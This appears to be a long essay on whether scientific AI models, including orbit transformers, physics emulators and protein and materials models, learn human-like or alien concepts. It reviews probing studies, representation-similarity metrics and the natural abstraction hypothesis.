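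A physicist needs only two numbers to describe a direction in a plane, the sine and cosine of its angle. To count how many numbers the network uses, Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe for direction, removed the part of the representation it used, and trained another probe on the rest. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the probes failed, and up to 80 times near the output.

Direction may still be a simple concept for the network. If the network stored the same sine and cosine in 20 separate places, this method would count 40 dimensions. The accuracy of successive probes followed a sawtooth pattern, which the team interprets as a sign of such repeated pairs. Individual units also responded most strongly to particular directions, which together covered the full circle. Neurons in the primate visual cortex respond in much the same way, so the network's representation of direction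 is closer to a brain's than to a physics textbook's.

Changing the network's representation of direction required changing many dimensions at once. When the researchers moved the representation along one probe's vector, the result missed the target angle by more than 80 degrees. When they used all the probes, the error fell below half a degree. But they also used probes to measure the resulting angle, so the experiment shows how widely the information is spread but doesn't show that the network's own predictions changed.

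Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the network reuses direction of motion when it separates possible from impossible events, as a physics simulator would reuse a velocity. The probes for direction of motion and the probes for possibility relied on nearly perpendicular parts of the representation, overlapping no more than random directions would. The researchers conclude that the network has separate representations for separate tasks and no shared set of state variables.

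That conclusion may be too strong. A cube's change into a cone can be detected without tracking which way the cube was moving, so direction is useful for only some of the impossible events. The network might also use direction at an earlier step and store the result elsewhere. Both abilities depend partly on short-range attention in the layers where they appear. When the researchers suppressed it, the share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

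Walrus seems to behave differently, since adding a single direction to its activity can create vortices. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a network's training data and task determine whether it has compact physical variables.

### Orbits without Newton's force

Planetary orbits allow a comparison between two familiar descriptions. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force between the planet and the Sun:

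F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics by giving it new tasks with little training data. If a network organizes orbits by mass, relative position and velocity, it should extend what it learns about one planet to others in a similar state. This network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

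In a second test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described those predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different laws. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

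The comparison gave the simpler model an advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer may have been unable to infer the masses from the positions it received. Missing masses could explain errors in the strength of the force. They are a less convincing explanation for a force law that leaves out distance, since the transformer did receive the positions.

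Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When these networks reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks had kept the distinctions they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the others.

### Training choices that change the result

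Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the transformer's training had made Newton's law hard to learn. They identified three causes and tested a remedy for each.

The first cause was the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained network's symbols explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. The force depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without accurate positions. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

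The second problem arose when the network represented positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors grew as it fed its predictions back in as input, and planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to tolerate its own errors. It then predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins.

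Even with both remedies, the network learned Newton's description only after the researchers also shortened the history it was given. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, but only by using the force. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where it moves 0.2 radians per step, might go from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but the Sun's pull moves it 0.040 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199). That shift is approximately the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, or 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. A network given only two positions has to calculate this shift, while one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

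Probes found this difference inside the networks. The table gives the share of variation that the best linear probe explained:

| Positions the network could see | Newton's force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The lower figures are harder to interpret because force and ellipse are closely related, so a probe for one may succeed partly by picking up information about the other. An untrained network would be a useful baseline, as it was in Bao's experiment.

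The reply does not overturn the result of Vafa and colleagues. A probe shows that the force is easy to read from a network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses it on a new task, and a network could pass one test and fail the other. Liu and colleagues also used simpler data, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. Their work does show that failing to find Newton's force in one transformer is weak evidence about transformers in general. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, mentions another way to find the same law, using a network whose design already represents separate bodies and the forces between pairs of them.

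Both descriptions that Liu and colleagues found are familiar to physicists, and Kepler's is older than Newton's. They suspect that a network using forces, as Newton's description does, would cope better with situations unlike its training data. On ordinary orbits, however, networks given a long history of each orbit made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only for accuracy on such orbits would therefore favour Kepler's description.

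## Whether different scientific models learn similar representations

The networks trained on planetary orbits show that a concept inside a single network may depend as much on how people trained the network as on the data. One check is to compare networks that different teams built separately. If they organize the same proteins or molecules in similar ways, the cause is probably something they share, such as the structure of the data.

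### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and networks that learn enough from either kind of data should represent the scene in much the same way.

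Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge for three reasons. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that does many tasks. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best representation f then satisfies

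f(a)·f(b) = log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] + constant

The same fraction appears in the mutual information between two columns of a protein alignment. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, two photographs occur together just as often as their captions do, so both kinds of data lead to the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose information, so models' representations can converge only on what their inputs have in common. They also limit their Platonic representation hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks. A special-purpose system, such as one that predicts protein structures, might find a shortcut that other systems don't share. The hypothesis therefore makes no firm prediction about most scientific models.

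### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers often compare two networks' representations by checking which items each network places close together, because each network has its own axes and comparing them number by number doesn't work. For example, one network might represent a pendulum by its angle a and velocity w, and another by a + w and a − w. The numbers differ, but every distance between states is √2 times as large in the second network, so each state has the same nearest neighbours in both.

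The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* does this by listing each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and averaging the share that the two lists have in common. Suppose networks A and B each place five molecules along a line, and k is 2:

| Molecule | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 0 | methanol, ethanol | methanol, ethanol | 2 |
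| Methanol | 1 | 10 | water, ethanol | ethanol, ethane | 1 |
| Ethanol | 3 | 13 | methanol, water | methanol, ethane | 1 |
| Ethane | 7 | 18 | methane, ethanol | ethanol, methanol | 1 |
| Methane | 8 | 30 | ethane, ethanol | ethane, ethanol | 2 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.7. Random lists would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, where k is the number of neighbours listed per item and n is the number of items, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance. The score also ignores distance, so methane's row counts as full agreement even though methane is right beside ethane in A and far from everything in B.

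Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, but the shared fraction reached only 0.16. They compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each item in a set of 1,024 captioned images, so chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

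*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take text strings that describe a molecule, while others take protein sequences, protein structures or the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms. Most of the coordinate-based models are *interatomic potentials*, networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The study also included three general-purpose language models.

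They gave the models the same structures and compared the models' representations in the last layer before the output. Their main score uses only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models, and measures how well the models agree on the similarity of each pair.

Models that read molecules as strings and models that read them as coordinates were more alike than any pair of language and vision models that Huh and colleagues had tested. The strings do not record a molecule's shape, but the small molecules in this test were all near their lowest-energy shape, which depends mostly on which atoms are bonded, so the two inputs contained much the same information. An earlier, 49-model version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* described the agreement between input types as "modest" for molecules and materials. Agreement between protein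 sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best case for small molecules.

Interatomic potentials with smaller energy errors had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. This fits the hypothesis, but some of the trend may come from the task. The last layer has to contain the energy in a form the output can use, so two accurate models must have at least that much in common. Comparing earlier layers would help show how much more they share.

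One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and one of the models it differed from does much better on a broader test. Even so, a model can be accurate on a given set of molecules without learning the common representation.

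### Agreement on unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues then compared the materials models on larger and more varied molecules, which were unlike most of their training data. For this they used the *information imbalance*. Take each item's nearest neighbour in network A and find its rank among the item's neighbours in network B. Then

Δ(A→B) = 2 × (average rank) ÷ (number of items)

If each item's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest neighbour in B, the average rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the networks have nothing in common, the average rank is about half the number of items and Δ is about 1. Δ can differ when measured from B to A, because A may preserve distinctions that B loses.

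On familiar materials, the weaker models differed from one another, and each had apparently learned its own flawed solution. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models made poor predictions but contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a representation that leaves out important chemistry. For example, networks that all sorted unfamiliar molecules by size alone would agree almost perfectly while capturing very little about the molecules. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that models have learned the true structure of what they represent.

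When tested on familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset had the most similar representations, but on unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture were most similar. People choose both the data and the architecture, so part of the similarity between models comes from human choices.

### How much agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common, for two reasons. First, some scores compare the similarities of all pairs of items. For the most common of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by chance rises with the number of values in each representation relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two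 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items of one network so that images no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole analysis many times. They took as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded, and calculated

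calibrated score = (observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

with negative results set to zero. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Before calibration, CKA scores between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbour score's correlation remained about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found that shared structure depends on a loose standard of agreement, since only about 5% of the agreement remained when two networks had to give nearly equal distances or similarities to the pairs they both linked.

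In reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the calibration can itself remove a real trend, because the chance level of a best match over layers can rise faster with model size than the score does. For one family of language models, calibrating the best match turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). With fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. The paper concludes that convergence on overall distances remains an open question.

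Shi and colleagues also point out that Edamadaka and colleagues did not calibrate their similarity scores. The lack of calibration matters most for the link between accuracy and similarity, which is based on only 1,000 structures. The models may really have similar representations, but the increase in similarity with accuracy may be partly an artefact.

### Galaxies in images and spectra

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used calibrated scores to compare eleven families of models on galaxies that several telescopes had observed. Most of the models were trained on everyday photographs, some with text as well. One of the exceptions, Specformer, was trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength.

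The team used linear probes to test how well the models represented three quantities that astronomers already use: redshift (which indicates distance), the total mass of a galaxy's stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. Within a family, the neighbour score between models of adjacent sizes correlated at about 0.7 with the larger model's performance on these probes. Across families, the correlation was about 0.45. CKA showed no clear trend in either comparison, as the Aristotelian hypothesis predicts.

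Image models that did better on the probes also shared more nearest neighbours with Specformer, a model trained on galaxy spectra. An image and a spectrum of the same galaxy look nothing alike, so this agreement probably comes from properties of the galaxy. This is also the part of the study most relevant to non-human data, because most of the other models learned from photographs that people took.

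Borrell and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the representations of 21 pairs of image models. This reduced the similarity between the two models' representations in every pair, while removing random directions did not reduce it. The information these models share therefore includes some concepts familiar to astronomers.

One family, DINOv3, did not follow the trend. Its smaller models were trained to imitate a much larger one, and the larger of these were more like this teacher and less like the other families. The team left DINOv3 out of most later tests. Agreement increased with model size in 62% of comparisons with DINOv3 included and in 74% without it. Leaving out a family because it behaved differently makes the trend look more general than it is.

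### Conflicting results for models of atoms

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven interatomic potentials by describing each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, so every model's description had the same 100 entries. All seven models grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine in order along a smooth path. A model with random weights did not group them this way, so the pattern comes from training. Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, presents the result as support for the Platonic hypothesis.

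The neighbour scores in the same study were much less favourable, below 0.38 for every pair of models. They were close to zero between the Orb-v3 models and the *equivariant* ones, whose design ensures that predicted forces turn with the material. The potentials seem to share a broad layout of the elements but differ in which atoms they represent as most alike. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for images and text, where neighbours matched but the overall layout did not.

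The result also conflicts with that of Edamadaka and colleagues, who found strong agreement between some Orb-v3 models and MACE, one of the equivariant families. Shi and colleagues list several possible reasons. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each representation over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms, and the two teams used different materials and scores. Averaging probably makes agreement more likely. Two networks could differ in which of thousands of nearly identical oxygen atoms they place closest together, yet both represent one titanium oxide as similar to another. Shi and colleagues suggest applying both scores to the same samples to find the cause.

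In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map to reconstruct one model's representation from another's. They measured the error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means the map explains none of the variation. Across four potentials, the average error was 0.66, which leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained (0.66²). Fitting a separate map for each small region lowered the error to 0.37, or about 14% unexplained. The models therefore share more information than a single linear map can recover, but they arrange it differently.

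Chorna and colleagues do not find this surprising. Training a network to predict energy does little to constrain its whole representation, because the network could store the energy in one number and use the other numbers for unrelated properties of the atoms. This also weakens the idea that models that predict well must all learn the same concepts.

### Shared ancestry among proteins

Edamadaka and colleagues found their strongest agreement between input types in protein models, but shared ancestry could explain this. Proteins with a common ancestor, called *homologs*, usually have similar sequences and similar shapes. As Shi and colleagues note, the comparison used only the 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 structures, and many of those could be close homologs. A haemoglobin's neighbours would then be other haemoglobins whether a model used sequences or coordinates. A program that only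 counted matching letters in the sequences might produce much the same lists of neighbours.

Shi and colleagues propose comparing every model with a reference based only on sequence similarity. Researchers could also repeat the test on proteins without close relatives in the set. If the agreement between models disappeared, shared ancestry would be enough to explain it. Shared ancestry seems quite likely to explain much of the agreement, because many of the features that sparse autoencoders find in protein models correspond to protein families.

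Some of the agreement may arise simply because the 59 models include ESM3 and ProstT5 twice each, once with sequences as input and once with structures. Both entries in each pair use the same network, so agreement between them would not show that separate networks had converged.

### From "shared by models" to "shared with humans"

A concept found in several independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one network. However, the models may agree because they share a dataset, training target, type of architecture or teacher model. Many weather emulators, for example, learn from ERA5. If the physics-based model behind ERA5 makes a systematic error, all of these emulators could learn it, and researchers could mistake their agreement for a discovery about the atmosphere.

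Even if the shared structure is real, people may not recognize it. The neighbour score uses no human labels, so two protein models that grouped proteins by a property unknown to biologists would score as well as two that grouped them by family. Huh and colleagues add that people often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning, so models could converge on human-like representations because of their designers' preferences, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

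Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". The same question applies to the prophage feature in Evo 2, and finding a similar feature in a second genome model would not show whether "prophage" is the right name. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the network does with a representation, which interventions are designed to test.

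To learn whether humans share the structure, researchers have to compare the models with people. Huh and colleagues did this for colour and found that the distances between colours in language models roughly match those that people perceive. Researchers could run a similar test for proteins by asking biologists which proteins in a set are most alike, treating their answers as another network's neighbour lists, and calculating the same score.

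Researchers could extend the experiment by Borrell and colleagues by removing every direction that a probe links to a familiar concept, not just three, and measuring how much the models still agree. Any remaining agreement would reflect something the models share and people have not named. Specialists could then test whether it is learnable. The results would also help test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that humans and machines tend to arrive at the same concepts.

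## Whether these findings answer the worry

The worry about alien concepts starts from the data. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner's concepts depend on the data it learns from.
2. Protein, genome and physical models learn from data outside human perception.
3. Data outside human perception lead to concepts without human counterparts.
4. Therefore, the concepts in these models are largely alien.

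The premises don't show that these concepts are alien. A concept without a human counterpart is unfamiliar, but people might still learn it, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. The concepts would be alien only if people could not learn them even with help, and where the data came from gives no reason to believe that.

The findings *undercut* the argument if they show that strange data give no reason to expect alien concepts, though the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. They *sidestep* the worry if they answer a different question. Finding out whether these models contain any familiar concepts can still leave open what else they contain.

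### Concepts of things nobody has sensed

The case for undercutting targets premise 3. Nobody can see or feel two amino acids touching. Researchers learned which residues are in contact by passing X-rays through protein crystals and calculating the atoms' positions from the scattered rays. Linus Pauling and his colleagues worked out the alpha helix in 1951 from the lengths and angles of chemical bonds, years before anyone had determined the structure of a whole protein. Exons were discovered in 1977, when two teams paired a virus's messenger RNA with its DNA and saw, under an electron microscope, loops of DNA that had no match in the RNA. Vorticity is a less clear example because anyone can watch a whirlpool, but a smooth flow whose layers slide past each other also has vorticity, and there it can be found only by calculation.

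People therefore used instruments and theory to build these concepts from data they could not perceive directly. Studies of trained networks show that a very different learner can arrive at matching distinctions. A regression fitted on 20 proteins could read contacts from ESM-1b, and SAE features matched Swiss-Prot labels in a trained ESM-2 but not in a scrambled one. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule.

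A weaker version of the worry remains, in which such data *often* lead to concepts without human counterparts. The history of science cannot rule this out, because textbooks contain only the concepts that people managed to form. The record of discovery would look equally successful whether or not proteins had regularities beyond human grasp. Rejecting the weaker version requires a reason to expect different learners to form the same concepts.

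### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed such a reason. An *abstraction*, in his sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. The introductory website AISafety.info uses the example of a wheel. Describing all its atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but its shape, its rotation and a few other properties are enough to predict how it affects everything else. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the physical world allows such summaries, that they are roughly the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learners will find them too.

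A gas shows how the same summary could be natural for any observer. Molecules collide so often that small uncertainties about their positions grow rapidly. After a short time, almost the only facts about the gas's starting state that help predict its behaviour are those that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy and the number of molecules. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a strong reason to track those quantities and discard the rest.

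Wentworth accepts premise 1. People who have never encountered snow will probably have no concept of it, so concepts depend on data. But if those people move somewhere snowy, they immediately recognize snow as a distinct thing. A biologist who lacks one of ESM-2's concepts might likewise pick it up after seeing the right proteins. Wentworth expects most unfamiliar machine concepts to be learnable in this way, except perhaps those of systems so large that their concepts would not fit in a human brain.

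The comparison with snow favors the hypothesis, because people new to snow can already see and feel it well, while people new to a protein feature have a list of sequences and a column of numbers. Pointing at examples may not be enough for them to learn it, and how much more they would need is an empirical question.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of the hypothesis in *Natural Latents*. They consider two learners that assign the same probabilities to everything they observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, called *latents*. They ask when one learner's latents must be a function of the other's, so that a translation is guaranteed to exist. The answer involves *redundancy*, which means that a latent can be worked out from any one part of the system, and *mediation*, which means that the parts are independent of each other once the latent's value is known.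 A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, at least approximately.

The toy alignment used earlier to explain coevolution shows why these conditions matter. Positions 12 and 57 hold K and E in half of the species, and E and K in the other half. A biologist might describe each species by a variable B, which records which way round the charges are. B is redundant, because either position alone reveals it. Now suppose a network uses an unfamiliar variable N that mediates between the positions, so that once N is known, one position gives no further information about the other. Given N, the value of B read from position 12 is then independent of the value read from position 57. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Fixing N must therefore fix B, which means that B is a function of N, however strange N looks.

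This is a reason to expect familiar concepts inside unfamiliar models. It applies best to properties that show up in many parts of the data, such as membership of a protein family, which a biologist can often recognize from either half of a sequence. It may also explain why protein models contain so many features for families.

The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee in the other direction, that the network's concepts are functions of the biologist's. The network's concepts would have to be redundant, and the biologist's variables would have to account for everything that the parts of a protein share. Existing theories of proteins do not account for all of it. The theorem also assumes that the network and the biologist predict equally well. That assumption fails where a network predicts better than any human theory, and an alien concept would be most likely in those cases.

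*Natural Latents* therefore supports the claim that good models will contain many human concepts, but places no limit on what else they contain. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that a network's internal concepts could in principle be totally different from a person's, but takes interpretability results so far as a sign that they are "not totally alien". AISafety.info says the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition, which makes it hard to say exactly what would refute it.

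### Do learners have to be alike to share concepts?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike, not because the world divides up in a particular way. The essay describes four ways in which they may need to be alike.

To form similar concepts, two systems need similar senses. A system with a colour camera may form a concept of blue, while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera will not. The two systems need similar surroundings, since someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. They also need similar goals and similar limits on memory and processing.

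For the last two, the essay uses a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. The player earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly by storing a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. A program that has to be short will instead use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring changes to reward black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim, the short program will need "middle" and "rim" instead, even though the grid is the same.

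Protein models differ from biologists in all four respects, and memory seems especially relevant. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that ESM-2 stores a vast collection of motif pairs, which resembles the 36 separate rules more than the two categories. A person cannot remember billions of statistics and so has a strong incentive to look for a compact theory of folding, but there is less pressure on a network with hundreds of millions of weights to find one. The goals also differ, because training rewards the network for filling in letters, not for explaining anything.

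A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* replies that humans cannot see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful human concepts. On this view, learners with different senses can still come to agree, but they need to be more capable first. The commenter also argues that each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a limited learner will use some of them and miss others. Learners with different goals would then select different abstractions from the same set. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose learners with different goals failed to agree.

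The essay also discusses the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, which seems to support natural abstractions. The essay responds that humans learned it only because some of them wanted to, and after years of study. This is a good objection to the claim that learners agree *by default*. But it does not help get from premise 3 to its conclusion, because a concept that people can acquire through years of study is learnable. The essay gives much more reason to expect unfamiliar concepts in protein models than alien ones.

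Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, take a position between the two sides. *Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and objective. They propose that two systems share representations where their constraints overlap and differ elsewhere. Bats use echoes, rats use whiskers and people use their eyes, but all three can detect a solid obstacle because they have to avoid bumping into things.

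This fits the protein results well. Contacts matter to biologists because they determine a protein's shape, and they are useful to a network because they link distant letters. The biologist's goal differs from the network's task, but both depend on the same physical fact. Where no such fact connects them, Bosch and colleagues would expect their concepts to differ, without either being in error. Unmatched features would then deserve study as possible adaptations to the network's task.

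Their evidence comes from animals, people and image networks, so it applies to proteins only by analogy. But one of their examples raises a problem for premise 1. Image networks trained in the usual way rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape, even though the networks learn from photographs that people took. The origin of the data is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model will share human priorities, which weakens both the original argument and any reassurance based on training a system with human data.

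### A version of the worry that does not depend on perception

Without premise 3, there is still reason to expect alien concepts. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) raises a similar worry based on the success of neural networks in science. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his trainer. Many networks similarly succeed by using cues that stop working outside their training data. Boge worries instead about networks that succeed because they have found something real and general for which humans have no concept.

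Boge argues that such networks have *functional concept proxies*, internal structures that function as concepts within a certain task, rather than full concepts. A network that separates particle collisions by a quantity equivalent to mass may have nothing equivalent to "particle" or "decay", and so may lack the connections that make mass a concept for a physicist. This makes the problem worse in one respect, because a network without the surrounding concepts could not explain its discovery to anyone.

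This version of the worry rests on large, poorly understood data sets and on accurate prediction. It does not depend on whether people can perceive the data, so the history of contacts and exons does not answer it. The successful searches described so far answer it only if they show what the rest of the network contains.

### Researchers find what they look for

Most of the studies began with a human concept or used human concepts to choose what to examine. Simon and Zou kept the SAE that best matched Swiss-Prot, and Brixi and colleagues searched Evo 2 for one named concept at a time. Boge makes the same point about SciNet, whose bottleneck numbers were easy to interpret because the researchers already knew which constants of the pendulum to plot them against. SciNet would also produce such numbers for a system that nobody understands, but researchers would have no known constants to plot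 them against. Boge adds that physicists struggled for a long time to reach the concepts of quantum mechanics, so it would be surprising if equally exotic ones could simply be read off a network.

The best reply is that a biased search can still fail, and several did. MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for blocking events, and Vafa and colleagues could not recover Newton's force from their transformer. The successes are therefore evidence about the networks as well as about the people searching.

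That reply defends only the claim that familiar concepts are present. A search based on a list of human concepts can't detect alien ones, so it can't show that they are absent. This search bias is the most serious reason to think that the findings don't address the worry.

### Labels inferred from the same sequences

Another problem is that many of the labels are themselves inferred from sequence. Laboratories have tested only a small share of known proteins. For many others, curators and programs infer a function or domain because the sequence resembles a tested protein's. A network trained on sequences can match these labels by learning sequence patterns, without learning anything about function.

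Suppose a database lists 100 proteins as having a certain enzyme activity. Experiments confirmed 10 of them, and curators inferred the other 90 from sequence similarity. But 10 of those 90 have actually lost the activity through mutation, and another 40 proteins that nobody has tested perform the same reaction with quite different sequences. A feature that responds only to the sequence similarity will be active on exactly the 100 listed proteins, so its measured F1 score is 1. Scored against the true activity, it has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 40 false negatives, so its F1 is 180/230, or about 0.78. The measured score doesn't reflect these errors because the database labels contain the same ones.

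A match with circular labels still shows that the network makes a familiar distinction, so it counts against the worry about alien concepts. The circularity makes it doubtful that the network has learned what an enzyme *does*, but "looks like the known members of this family" is also a human concept, and biologists use it every day.

Circularity also does not affect every result. Contact labels come from laboratory structures, which researchers determine without relying on coevolution, and exon labels come partly from RNA sequenced from cells. Circularity therefore weakens many of the 143 concepts in InterPLM more than the contact maps of Rao and colleagues. The contact results alone would still refute premise 3 as a general rule, though they would provide less evidence of how often it fails.

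### Data that people have already shaped

Premise 2 is doubtful for the physical models, because human theory helped to produce both Walrus's simulations and GraphCast's weather records.

The distance from the input to the human concept can also be very short. In a two-dimensional flow, vorticity is

ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

where u is the eastward velocity and v the northward velocity. If the fluid moves east at 3 metres per second, and at 1 metre per second one metre further north, with no northward motion, then ω = 0 − (1 − 3)/1 = 2 per second. A network that receives velocities on a grid can calculate this by subtracting neighbouring values. Finding vorticity inside it is weak evidence that non-human data lead to human concepts, because people supplied the velocities.

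Training data generated from human theory can also keep a model from learning what the theory leaves out. Boge gives an example from particle physics, where researchers often train networks on simulated collisions. To simulate a hypothetical particle, they have to assume a mass for it, and a network trained on the result may fail to recognize a particle with a different mass. Similarly, an emulator trained on a fluid simulation has little chance to learn physics missing from the simulation's equations.

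The physical studies show what a learner does with variables that humans chose, while the original argument was about data that humans had no part in shaping. Defenders of these studies can fairly reply that the equations of motion contain no term for a hurricane or a vortex. People noticed these patterns in the atmosphere and in solutions of the equations, and named them because they last and have effects. A network that treats a hurricane as a unit has done something similar, which makes the cyclone results interesting as examples of how concepts form.

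Protein and DNA sequences come much closer to that description. Evolution produced the sequences, and no theory of folding or gene regulation helped generate them. Biologists did decide which species to sequence and chose a four-letter code that leaves out the chemical marks cells add to DNA. Evo 2's developers also gave extra weight to the regions around genes. These choices affect which patterns a network sees most often, but they do not add information about contacts or helices to the sequences. The case for undercutting therefore rests mainly on the biological models.

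### Models that may be too weak

Alien concepts might appear only in models that understand their subject better than people do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* illustrates this with a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In the chart, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. Concepts become clearer and easier to recognize as models approach human ability, then become alien as models surpass it.

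If the curve is right, the larger versions of ESM-2 could be on the part where models become more recognizable. In Parsan and colleagues' comparison, the number of matched concepts rose with model size. Someone who believes in natural abstractions would predict this rise, but so would someone who expects alien concepts to appear only once models surpass human ability. The rise does count against the theory that every improvement makes a network stranger.

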